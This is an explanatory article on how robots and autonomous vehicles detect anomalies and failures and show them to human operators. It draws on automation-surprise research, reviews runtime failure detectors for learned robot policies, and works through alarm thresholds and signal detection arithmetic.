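# How robots show unexpected behaviour to their operators

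## What counts as unexpected behaviour, and who needs to see it

Robots, driverless vehicles and drones can work for long stretches without anyone steering them, but somebody is usually still responsible for what they do. That person, the operator, may stand on a warehouse floor, sit behind the wheel of a test car or watch a screen in another city. Some of what the machine does will surprise the operator, who will also miss some behaviour that ought to be surprising. Showing such behaviour to the operator depends partly on sensors and software and partly on human attention, which psychologists were studying in process plants and cockpits decades before driverless taxis appeared.

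### Anomaly, fault and failure

An anomaly is a departure from a specification, a model's prediction or a person's expectations. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines anomalies to include deviations from specifications, design documents and standards, as well as from "someone's perceptions or experiences". The definition does not imply harm. A fault is a defect in hardware, software or data that can cause a failure. A failure occurs when the robot does not do what it was meant to do, or does it unsafely.

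Engineers of dependable computers have long studied faults and failures, and later work builds on the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004). Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* arranges the terms in a sequence. Activation turns a fault into an error, which is a wrong value or state inside the system. The error propagates outwards until it becomes a failure, which can then cause a fault in another system.

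Suppose a warehouse robot with wheels, a camera and an arm fetches boxes from shelves and takes them to a packing station. One morning a pallet blocks its usual aisle. The planning software computes a route that the robot has never taken, and the box arrives on time. The new route is an anomaly, even though nothing is wrong. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Robotic Missions* (Chirayil Nandakumar, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) describes almost the same case, in which a robot with a motion planner that learned by trial and reward takes a completely new path and reaches its goal in about the usual time.

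In the afternoon, the same robot picks up the wrong box. Two products in similar packaging stand side by side, and the recognition software gives the wrong one a score of 0.98. The gripper closes with its normal force, the weight is within the normal range, and the software logs a completed pick. Engineers call this a silent failure because the robot's own monitoring does not detect it and so does not report it. The robot also has a fault that has not yet caused a failure. A sensor in one wheel has begun to wear, but the controller corrects for it well enough that every delivery still reaches the right place.

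The wrong box may only annoy a customer, but in other settings the same mistake does more harm. In *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin (2026) discuss robots that sort radioactive waste inside sealed gloveboxes, where a bad grasp on a sharp object can tear the robot's protective sleeve and even breach containment. They add that small undetected errors may compound into severe ones.

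### Unexpected relative to what

Behaviour is unexpected only relative to some standard, and the choice of standard determines what a robot should show. The wrong grasp clearly deviated from the customer's order, but it was statistically unremarkable compared with earlier grasps. The supervisor was looking elsewhere and had no expectation about it.

Unexpected behaviour is easiest to identify when it breaks a written specification. If the robot may not exceed a set speed near people, a program can compare the measured speed with the limit, and a useful message gives the rule and the measurement that broke it. But a specification can leave things out. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, therefore count it as a service failure when a system breaks its specification and also when "the specification did not adequately describe its function". For example, a robot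 can obey every written rule and still set a crate of glasses down on its side, because no rule required it to keep the crate upright.

A statistical model of normal operation can be used to detect problems that nobody foresaw. Engineers record ordinary runs, and a detector compares new readings with those records to score how abnormal the current situation is. A high score can mean different things. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between readings that are extreme (beyond a threshold), isolated (far from almost all others) and abnormal (inconsistent with a trusted model). It gives the example of an auditor who finds one organisation with an enormous income and an enormous tax bill, but an ordinary ratio between them. Similarly, a robot's motor current can be the highest of the week but normal for the load on the arm. Because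 rarity alone is weak evidence of harm, an alert from such a detector needs to show both the reading and what it was compared with.

Normal behaviour also depends on assumptions. Gupta and colleagues describe it with a function *F* that applies only while a set of assumptions *A* holds. When a robot designed for flat floors moves onto a slope, *A* no longer holds, perhaps before any reading strays far from *F*. They wrote that robotic detectors at the time did not monitor *A*. The operator needs to know that the robot has left the conditions its model of normal behaviour was built for, which an alert such as "motor current high" does not convey.

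The operator also has their own idea of what the robot will do, which psychologists call a mental model. Rushby's *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* shows how engineers can look for mismatches between this model and the machine's behaviour before they surprise anyone. Engineers describe both the machine's behaviour and the operator's presumed understanding as sets of states with rules for moving between them, and a program then searches for sequences in which the two diverge. The method needs both descriptions in that form, and a learned policy (a control program that turns sensor readings into actions and is trained from data) does not come with such a description.

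Even professionals can have incomplete mental models of the automation they use. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which aircraft automation had behaved unexpectedly. The share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19% to 86%, depending on the scenario. The pilots were explaining the events rather than flying through them, so the figures measure knowledge, not performance under pressure, but such a wide range suggests that most of the people who work with the automation don't fully understand some of its behaviours. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* distinguishes inadequate mental models from inadequate information about what the automation is currently doing, and argues that the two problems need different remedies. For example, a warehouse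 supervisor who has never learned that a robot reverses out of narrow aisles needs training, while a colleague who knows this but can't tell when the robot is about to do it needs a light or display that signals its next move.

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as an automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argued that definitions both too narrow and too broad had weakened models of how people respond, and they reviewed three aviation safety events that did not easily fit the narrow definition. A reply, *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), focused on the interface, which has to convey what the automation is doing even when the automation "performs as designed" and a safety event still follows. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, preferred to keep several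 definitions in use, while Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to place failures within a system of several people and several machines. The definition matters for robots because a company that looks only for broken components will miss cases where a robot handles the wrong box with every component working.

### Who can see what, and who can do anything about it

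Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two properties that automation needs to work with people. Observability means that people can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next. Directability means that they can redirect it when they see a need to. The people around a robot can rarely observe and redirect it to the same degree.

| Person | Can usually see | Can usually do |
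|---|---|---|
| On-site supervisor | The robot, the floor around it, a screen of alerts | Stop the robot, clear an obstacle, call an engineer |
| Safety driver (in a test vehicle) | The road, the vehicle's motion, a display in the cab | Brake and steer at once |
| Remote assistant | Camera images and status data, after some network delay | Answer the robot's question or approve a route, without steering |
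| Engineer | Logs and recordings from many robots, mostly afterwards | Change the software, the alarm settings or the specification; withdraw the robot |
| User (a passenger, a packer) | The result, and whatever the robot displays to customers | Reject the result, ask for help or a stop |
| Bystander | Movement, lights and sounds | Step aside, warn somebody, sometimes press an emergency stop |

The supervisor, the safety driver and the remote assistant are operators in the strict sense, because overseeing the robot is their job, but they may see less than others do. The packer who opens the wrong box is the first person who can notice the failed grasp, and can help only if there is a way to report it. Nobody on the floor can see the worn wheel sensor, which shows up as a slow drift in the engineer's records. A bystander has no screen and no training, so a robot about to swing its arm has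 to show this by movement, light or sound. A remote assistant, who gives advice or information from a distance, may be dividing attention among several robots and will know only what each robot's cameras show of the scene.

### Three older arguments

Modern discussion of these problems largely began with work on factories and aircraft. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can add to the operator's difficulties. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which is typically watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. Without practice at manual control, operators lose both their skill and their sense of what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get that sense. She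 also cited vigilance experiments which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. The process therefore needs an automatic alarm, and somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

Bainbridge's point about concealment applies most directly to robots. Automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until the trend can no longer be controlled, much as the warehouse robot's controller hides the wear in its sensor. Gradual decline is therefore a drawback in a machine that somebody has to monitor, and Bainbridge concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

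In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989, published in print in 1990) blamed inadequate feedback rather than automation itself. In 1985 an outer engine on a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and by then the crew had no time to work out the cause before the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet. On another flight, an autopilot was offsetting the imbalance from a massive fuel leak when the second officer remarked on an odd gauge reading, which led the captain to notice that the control wheel was at an angle. In both cases the wheel's position was evidence of the problem, but nothing drew the crew's attention to it.

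Norman suggested that a human first officer, correcting by hand, would probably have said aloud that the plane needed more and more correction. That is conjecture, and another of his cases gives reason to doubt it. When a commuter plane crashed in 1979, the captain had become incapacitated, but the first officer did not realise it because this captain hardly ever answered him anyway. Norman used the crash to show that feedback can be missing even without automation, but it also shows that replacing a machine with a person does not guarantee feedback.

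*Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) deals with moments when an aircraft's automatic system does something its crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) summarises the argument and the studies behind it, which included simulator flights, surveys and incident reports. The mismatch begins before the surprise, for instance when a mistaken input or an automatic change of mode leaves the system set up for something other than what the pilots think. Surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew's mental model has gaps, and feedback is weak. Crews generally discovered the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from their displays, for example when the aircraft flew through the altitude at which it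 should have levelled off. Discovering it this late may leave too little time to recover.

Most such episodes ended harmlessly, which Woods and Sarter attribute to crews' skill at working around clumsy design. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) uses this point to criticise its own field, which tends to treat human variability as a liability although few of its solutions would work without it.

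### Five links and their product

These cases broke down at different points, and each point corresponds to a step on which protection depends. The robot has to detect the event. An interface has to show it to somebody, and that person has to notice, understand what it means, and act in time. The probability that all of this happens is a product:

P(protected) = P(detected) × P(shown | detected) × P(noticed | shown) × P(understood | noticed) × P(acted on in time | understood)

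The vertical bar means "given that", and each condition is that all the earlier links worked. If every factor is 0.9, the product is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the chain fails for about four events in ten even though each link seems reliable on its own. Making one link perfect raises the product only to 0.66. To reach 0.9 overall, each link would have to work about 98% of the time.

The formula is exact, but it is easy to use the wrong numbers in it. Each factor must be measured on events that have already passed the earlier links. A company is more likely to test the detector in one study and the operators in another, then multiply the averages. This gives the wrong answer when one cause weakens several links together. For example, dust on a camera can make the detector miss events and also spoil the picture a remote assistant relies on. Suppose a fifth of events occur in dust, where each link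 holds with probability 0.6, and the rest occur in clean air, where each holds with probability 0.975. Averaged over all events, each link holds with probability 0.9, as before. If the links are independent within each condition, protection succeeds 88% of the time in clean air and 8% of the time in dust. The overall rate is 72%, higher than the 59% obtained by multiplying the averages, and about two-thirds of the unprotected events occur in dust.

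Multiplying the failure rates of a task and its back-up gives too low a figure when a shared cause can make both fail. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin give the example of a task that fails 5% of the time and a recovery that also fails 5% of the time, for a combined failure rate of 0.25%. That figure is correct if recovery fails in 5% of the cases where the task has already failed. They do not state this condition, and their own gloveboxes give reason to doubt it, because clouded windows hamper both the cameras and the human operators. If recovery failed in half of those cases, the combined rate would be 2.5%, ten times as high.

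A robot can also be designed to need less from the human links. A minimal risk condition is a state, such as stopped at the roadside, that a robot enters when it cannot safely continue. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, but noted that an aircraft cannot shut down in the air. A drone has the same problem, and a car that stops in a live traffic lane creates a new hazard. Stopping a warehouse robot usually causes little disruption: it brakes, holds its arm still and waits for someone to come. But stopping, like alerting, depends on the first link. After the wrong grasp, every reading is normal, so the robot drives on to the packing station.

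## How a robot detects that something is wrong

Detectors use different standards of normal behaviour, but *Progress Probes P²* (2026) gives a general form that fits most of them. At each moment *t*, the detector reduces the sensor readings and actions recorded so far to a single number, the score *s*, which rises as the run strays from normal. The alarm sounds the first time *s* exceeds a threshold δ, and that moment is the detection time. A good detector rarely raises an alarm on a successful run and raises one early on a failed run. Lowering δ catches more failures, and catches them sooner, but also causes more false alarms, so the right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

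### Rules, timers and predicted motion

The simplest detectors check one reading against a fixed limit, such as the maximum speed allowed near people. These rules need little computation, run quickly and are easy to explain to an operator, but they cover only the problems someone anticipated.

A watchdog timer detects when a robot's control program has stopped responding. The program must reset the timer at short intervals, for example every 50 milliseconds. If the program crashes or freezes, the timer runs out and a separate circuit stops the motors, so the program doesn't have to report its own failure. The timer can't detect a mistake such as sending the arm to the wrong shelf, because the program is still running and resets the timer on schedule.

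Engineers can also put a timer on the task. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested several alarms for simulated robot arms, including one that tracks how long it has been since the hand last moved by more than a centimetre. For comparison, it also tested a clock that used no sensors and stopped every unfinished run at step 168 of 220. On one of the two main test sets, with needless restarts counted against them, the clock did about as well as never stopping a run, and the hand-movement alarm did worse than both.

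A detector with a good physical model of the robot can compare measured motion with predicted motion. Engineers call the difference the residual. If a command to the wheels should move the robot 50 centimetres in a second and it moves only 42, the residual is −8 centimetres. Engineers record residuals on healthy runs, calculate their mean μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of spread), and set alarm limits *k*σ above and below the mean, often with *k* = 3. With *k* = 3, a mean of zero and a σ of 2 centimetres, the residual of −8 centimetres is four standard deviations below the mean and sets off the alarm. A slipping wheel could be the cause.

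Limits of three standard deviations can produce many false alarms because robots check their readings often. If a healthy robot's residuals were independent and followed a bell curve, about 0.27% of them would fall outside the limits. At ten checks a second, that makes nearly a hundred false alarms an hour. Real residuals satisfy neither assumption exactly, but the example shows why engineers may prefer to set limits for whole runs rather than for single readings. Residuals also stay small whenever the robot does exactly what its software commanded, even if the command was wrong, as when the arm picks up the wrong box.

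A newer version of the method tries to raise the alarm before the motion happens. In *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to forecast the motion of a ship and of an office robot, and then to reconstruct its own forecast. A poor reconstruction suggests that the forecast is out of distribution, meaning unlike the data the network learned from. The system also repeats each forecast with random parts of the network switched off, and widely varying results indicate uncertainty. Each measure has its own limit, for example three standard deviations above the mean, so the system can label a forecast as normal or abnormal and, separately, as confident or uncertain. Isaku and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person for review.

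Isaku and colleagues report an AUROC of up to 0.98 for the ship and 0.96 for the office robot. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen abnormal case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the abnormal cases were artificial, created by simulating wind, waves and currents for the ship and adding noise to the office robot's position data. The office robot's detector also marked none of its forecasts as uncertain, which they read as a possible sign of overconfidence.

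### Models of normal sensor data

For many signals, such as camera images or the force on a gripper, engineers can't write an equation for what should happen. They can instead fit a statistical model to recordings of successful runs and score new data by how improbable it is under the model. *RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a normalizing flow, a network that converts complicated data into a bell-shaped distribution whose probabilities are easy to calculate. The system outlines the handled object in each camera image, represents it as a set of points, and calculates how probable the object's movement is given the arm's position, the gripper's state and the task.

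A detector that combines the robot's state with the object's motion helps catch failures in which each looks normal on its own. In one of the simulated tests, the gripper stayed open when it should have closed. The arm followed its usual path and the object stayed still, but the object should have risen with the arm. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.93 on this test. Across three kinds of anomaly, it scored about 0.08 higher than the best alternative, and on a real arm it raised the alarm within 100 milliseconds.

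Such models miss failures that resemble ordinary successes. With more data from successful runs, a model can learn that the warehouse robot's new route is harmless, but it won't necessarily learn to flag the wrong box.

### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Many recent detectors set their threshold by conformal calibration, a method that puts a limit on false alarms without assuming a bell curve. Suppose the engineers have recorded *n* successful runs that they did not use to train the detector. For each run they keep the highest score it reached at any point. They choose *a*, the share of successful runs on which they will accept a false alarm, sort the *n* scores from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at the score with rank

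⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *a*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With *n* = 99 and *a* = 0.05, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th score.

If a new successful run under the same conditions differs from the old ones only in coming later, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 95th-lowest old score only if it lands in one of the top five places, a 5% chance. The limit applies to a whole run, however many readings the run contains.

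A small calibration set leaves little choice of threshold. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used 19 successful runs for each task with *a* = 0.05. The rank is then 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest score of the 19 runs. With 18 runs, the formula would still give rank 19, which would not exist, so a 5% limit needs at least 19 runs. The 5% limit applies to the average false alarm rate across all the calibration sets that the engineers might have drawn. If runs are independent, a threshold from 19 runs has about a 14% chance of producing false alarms on more than a tenth of successful runs. With 99 runs, the chance falls to about 2.5%.

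Conformal calibration puts no limit on missed failures, because it uses no failed runs. A detector that produced random numbers would meet the 5% limit on false alarms but miss 95% of failures. The limit on false alarms also depends on new runs resembling those used for calibration. If the lighting or the floor changes, a threshold set from last month's runs may no longer keep false alarms below 5%.

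Some systems vary the threshold during the run because scores are often low at the start and rise later. They calculate an average score for each moment and add a margin wide enough that most successful runs stay below the threshold throughout. This works best when runs have similar lengths, because a given second should correspond to roughly the same stage of the task in each run.

### Detectors for learned policies

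Problems are harder to detect in a robot with a learned policy, because no engineer specified what it should do at each moment. Many current policies imitate human demonstrations. The policy plans a short sequence of actions, the robot carries out the first part, and the policy plans again from new camera images. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also takes a written instruction, so one policy can handle many tasks. Detectors for such policies look for unfamiliar inputs, inconsistent plans or patterns in the network's internal values that suggest a problem.

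Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, presented FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs. They wanted to avoid listing failures in advance, because even one policy can fail in many ways on a task as simple as placing a square on a peg. The square slipped out of the gripper early or late, landed at various angles, or never left the table. Their most consistent score comes from a network trained to convert the robot's observations into random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. The score is the squared distance from the centre of that distribution, which is small for familiar situations and large for unfamiliar ones.

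One study tested several scores for detecting failures on four simulated tasks and on a two-armed Franka robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. The unfamiliar conditions included a simulated camera moved 10 centimetres mid-run, a crumpled real towel, and a real towel of a new colour. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, where chance would give 50%. These figures use the best score in each setting, so a company that must choose one score beforehand should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

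On the real robot, when thresholds were set in familiar conditions, most scores did worse in unfamiliar ones, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. The successful runs in unfamiliar conditions were often slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that some should perhaps have counted as failures. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new setting helped, but someone has to notice that the setting has changed and collect those runs.

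*SAFE* (2025) addressed a different problem. A VLA may receive a new instruction, and engineers can't train a separate detector for each one. SAFE takes the numbers in the last layer of the policy's network, just before they become actions, and feeds them to a small second network trained on both successful and failed runs. The method relies on failures in different tasks producing similar numbers. In a plot of these numbers for one policy, failing runs from different tasks gathered in the same region, and one run entered that region at about the time the robot dropped a pot.

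The experiments tested the SAFE detector on simulated tasks and on 13 tasks with a real Franka arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each real task. On simulated tasks absent from its training, SAFE reached an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. The lead was modest, but SAFE added less than a millisecond to each step, while some alternatives had to compute ten plans instead of one.

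A detector can generally score failed runs higher than successful ones and still raise too many false alarms. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues built their own SAFE-style detector and aimed for false alarms on 5% of successful runs, but in new tasks the rate was 26.5%. The detector still generally gave failures higher scores than successes, but the successes' scores had risen, so more of them crossed the threshold.

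*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a system that tries to separate failures from harmless novelty by requiring two kinds of evidence. FIPER first measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are. It then has the policy generate many plans for the same situation and measures how scattered they are. Two tight groups of plans are no cause for concern, since a robot can sensibly pass an obstacle on either side, but plans scattered without clear groups suggest that the policy has no clear course of action. FIPER raises an alarm only if both measures stay high over a short period.

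Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). FIPER caught 91% of failures, on average after 30% of the maximum run length. But it also raised an alarm on 35% of successful runs, even though the calibration settings aimed for between 1% and 10%. The version with the best overall results used a separate threshold for each moment, which the mathematical guarantee does not cover. A version that the guarantee does cover raised false alarms on 16% of successful runs, but it caught only 72% of failures and raised its alarms later, after 47% of the maximum run length. Even 16% is above the target, probably because the tests included successful runs under conditions that the researchers had deliberately changed.

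*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) also combines two measures but raises an alarm when either is high. The first is the distance between the policy's current internal features and those it produced on its training data. The second is the mismatch between overlapping plans. If a robot plans one second of motion and carries out only the first half, the unused half should roughly match the start of the next plan. VLA-FAIL divides the mismatch by the robot's speed, because an error of a centimetre matters more in slow, precise work. It also smooths the result over time, because a single change of plan may be reasonable.

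The two measures caught different failures on six real tasks with two VLAs. Mismatched plans were good evidence of failure when the robot moved jerkily, while unusual features were better evidence when it endlessly repeated the same attempt. Together, the measures added one to three milliseconds to each planning step. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can still fail with ordinary features and consistent plans, for example by confidently stopping or ignoring its instruction. They also acknowledge that their method doesn't formally guarantee safety.

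Other systems from 2026 use different kinds of evidence. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only the actions the policy outputs, which helps when an operator has bought a robot without access to its internals. The paper reports that alarms sound before a failure becomes visible. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts the outcome of a proposed action and estimates the risk before the robot carries it out. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) replaces the full set of internal numbers with a smaller set of named features, which could make it easier to tell an operator why the alarm sounded. In simulation, these features separated failures from successes about as well as the full set did.

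| Detector | How well it found failures | False alarms on successful runs | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues | Balanced accuracy about 76% in simulation, 74% on real robots | Low in familiar conditions; nearly all runs in some unfamiliar ones | On average, before a successful run would have ended |
| *SAFE* | AUROC 0.78 on new simulated tasks | 26.5% in a later SAFE-style version that aimed for 5% | Sometimes before the moment that people marked as the failure |
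| FIPER, Römer and colleagues | 91% of failures caught | 35% | After 30% of the maximum run length |
| VLA-FAIL, Seligmann and colleagues | Area under the precision-recall curve 0.63 to 1.00 on real tasks | Depend on the threshold | Often earlier than rival methods of similar accuracy |
| *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* | AUROC 0.84 on a real robot (95% interval 0.64 to 1.00) | 13% on the real robot | In one comparison, typically 10 steps after the failure began |

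The figures cannot be used to rank the systems, because the tests used different robots, tasks and measures. For instance, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of alarms are true as the detector catches more failures, depends on how common failures were in the test. Detection times are not comparable either. FIPER's average covers only the failures it caught, so a detector that missed all the difficult cases could look fast. SAFE and VLA-FAIL count a miss as a detection at the end of the run.

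Run length can also make a detector look better than it is. A successful robot usually finishes early, while a failing one may continue until time runs out. In the simulations of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, all 262 failures lasted the full 220 steps, and a score that only counted steps reached a perfect AUROC of 1.00. Their progress alarm scored 0.98 over whole runs but only 0.64 on the early part alone. The SAFE-style detectors still did better than chance in the early part, so run length does not explain all of their success. Römer and colleagues had found a similar effect with scores that add up over time, which detected failed runs mainly because those runs were long, and therefore detected them late.

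An alarm can also sound before a run ends but too late to save it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the complete state of each simulation at regular points, then restarted it from those points to see which restarts could still succeed. Of 66 failures of one policy, only 14 had any point from which simply carrying on would probably have worked. A fixed recovery movement, in which the arm paused, released the object if necessary and backed away, raised the number to 34. The last such point typically came around step 64, whereas the progress alarm sounded on average at step 133. Real robots and better recovery methods may give different numbers, but the experiment shows why a detection time means little unless we also know when the failure became irreversible.

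### Checking progress from video

A robot can fail without moving oddly, for example by wiping the same clean spot again and again with smooth, consistent strokes. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) introduced Sentinel, a system that ran two detectors side by side, one for erratic behaviour and one for lack of progress. The first sampled many plans at each step and compared them with the plans from the step before. The second gave video of the run to a vision-language model, a general-purpose AI model that takes images and text and answers in words. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which has a chapter on Sentinel, explains that dividing failures this way allows a specialised detector for each kind.

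Later work has improved on both parts. Xu and colleagues found that comparing 256 sampled plans took 1.45 seconds per step, which was too slow for their real robots. Their own score took about 0.04 seconds. VLA-FAIL compares overlapping plans, which requires only one plan per step.

Vision-language models can take the purpose of a task into account, which a check on plans or forces cannot do, but they may miss where things are. Zhou and colleagues tested three such models from 2025 as monitors. GPT-5 reached an AUROC of 0.91 when the gripper failed to close and 0.89 when an object slipped. When the arm headed for the wrong compartment of a desk organiser, GPT-5 scored 0.49, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.52 and Claude 4.5 0.53, all close to chance. Newer models may do better on the same test. Zhou and colleagues also note that monitors which reason in several steps take seconds to respond, which may be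 soon enough to notice that a table is still dirty, but not to catch a falling glass.

A vision-language model can also filter the output of a faster detector. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) first finds anomalies by comparing camera images with stored demonstrations. A vision-language model then discards those that do not threaten the task, such as a change in the background. This can spare the operator many needless alerts, but the model may also discard a real failure that the detector had caught.

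### When the monitor fails with the robot

Almost every check described so far would miss the wrong box from the warehouse, a silent failure, because nothing in the robot's own data shows that the customer ordered a different one.

Adding another monitor helps only if it can be right when the robot is wrong. Two programs that share a dusty camera can fail together, and two networks trained on the same mislabelled photographs will confuse the same products. Several detectors for learned policies, including SAFE, FIPER and VLA-FAIL, take their input from inside the policy they monitor. This makes them fast, but if the policy's network discards the small difference between two labels, a detector that uses only that network's features cannot recover it. Comparing robots that share software doesn't solve the problem either. If every robotaxi in a fleet misreads a closed lane, each one will look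 normal beside the rest.

An independent channel uses a different source of information and, as far as possible, different hardware and software. At the packing station, a barcode scanner can compare the box with the order without using the robot's camera or its recognition software. A scale is also independent, but it is useless here because the two products weigh about the same. Engineers therefore have to check which failures each channel can detect, and whether it has its own power supply and wiring.

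The same problem can affect the picture that reaches the operator, which can be serious in remotely controlled surgery. The surgeon sits at a console, moves the instruments through hand controls and sees the patient through the robot's camera. If a fault freezes or delays the image, the surgeon may respond correctly to a scene that no longer exists. An attacker who altered the data on its way to the console could also show the surgeon a false but plausible picture. A failure detector that works from the same video would receive the false picture too. One of the detectors tested in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* is a vision-language model that uses the camera video as input, so it could not independently check that video.

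Designers can protect against frozen, delayed or altered camera images by giving the monitor evidence that arrives separately from the images. Position sensors in the arm, connected to a separate processor, can show that an instrument is moving while the image stands still. Time stamps can reveal delayed or repeated images, and digital signatures can reveal data altered in transit, although a signature cannot show that the sensor was right. When two channels disagree, the software should alert the operator, because it may have no reliable way to decide which one is correct. A stop control that does not pass through the same computer or network remains usable even if everything on the screen is false.

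### People as detectors

People near the robot can also detect mistakes, independently of its sensors. For example, a customer who ordered tea can tell that they have been given coffee. A robot that asks for help only when it is unsure would miss this mistake if it misheard the order without registering any uncertainty.

*Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (Terashima, Yano and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot that took orders and fetched items in a simulated restaurant. When something went wrong, users could press a single button on a tablet, without explaining the problem. A language model then used the order and the list of actions so far to infer what had probably failed and make a new plan. The robot completed 43 of 50 tasks (86%) with the button available, compared with 21 of 38 (55%) in an earlier experiment without it.

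The button cannot explain the whole difference. Users pressed it eight times, and Terashima and colleagues credit it with eight successes. Another 35 tasks succeeded without it, already 70% of all tasks. The two experiments had different participants, so the rest of the gap may reflect differences between the groups, or chance.

The same numbers roughly measure how well people detect a robot's mistakes. The robot made 15 mistakes that would have ruined the task. Users rescued the task in eight of these cases and apparently did not press the button in the other seven. Terashima and colleagues report that some users did not notice the robot's failure, while others tended not to press the button even when it did fail. This was especially common among primary school children, who also found it harder to predict the robot's next action and may not have known when to intervene.

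Questionnaire answers suggest that people liked having the button even if they never used it. Average anxiety about the robot's behaviour was 2.2 on a five-point scale with the button and 3.1 without it, although the two groups were again different people. Lower anxiety could make users more willing to work with the robot but also less watchful, and the experiment did not measure this. The participants were at an event and watched the robot from close by. Terashima and colleagues expect that people busy with something else would catch fewer of its mistakes.

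## How sensitive an alarm should be

A detector raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold that somebody has chosen. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1940s and 1950s, describes what the choice of threshold can and can't achieve.

### Four outcomes and one threshold

Suppose we divide a robot's working day into one-minute windows. In each window the robot either has a fault or doesn't, and the alarm either sounds or stays silent, so there are four possible outcomes.

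| | Fault present | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | Hit | False alarm |
| Alarm stays silent | Miss | Correct silence |

The detection rate is the share of faulty windows in which the alarm sounds, and the false alarm rate is the share of healthy windows in which it sounds. Engineers often report these two rates because they describe the detector itself. An operator who has just received an alert instead needs the alarm precision, which is the share of alerts that come from faulty windows. When no alert has come, the operator needs the negative predictive value, which is the share of silent windows that are healthy.

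In the standard model, the scores of healthy windows follow a bell curve, and the scores of faulty windows follow a second curve of the same width, further to the right. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the detector does no better than chance. In practice the curves nearly always overlap, so wherever engineers put the threshold, some healthy windows score above it and some faulty ones below. With a lower threshold, the detector misses fewer faults but raises more false alarms. Engineers can reduce both errors at once only by increasing d′, for example with a better sensor.

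Suppose the warehouse robot's detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 2%. Under the bell-curve model, its d′ is about 3.7. If the engineers raise the threshold until the false alarm rate is 0.1%, the detection rate falls to about 73%. To keep the detection rate at 95% with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, they would need a detector with a d′ of about 4.7.

The threshold also affects timing. In *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, Jones explains that an earlier collision warning gives a car's driver more time but is more likely to prove unnecessary, either because the sensor was wrong or because the hazard has since gone away. Similarly, a robot arm that drifts towards a shelf may correct its course a second later, so an alert can be accurate when it sounds and still be of no use.

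### Why most alerts about rare faults are false

Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 one-minute windows, and the detector has the rates given above, 95% and 2%. Out of 100,000 windows, 100 are faulty, and the alarm sounds in 95 of them. It also sounds in 2% of the 99,900 healthy windows, which makes 1,998 false alarms. The precision is therefore

95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 0.045

so only about 4.5% of alerts are true. One robot gives about ten alerts in an eight-hour shift, and the supervisor can expect a true one roughly every other shift.

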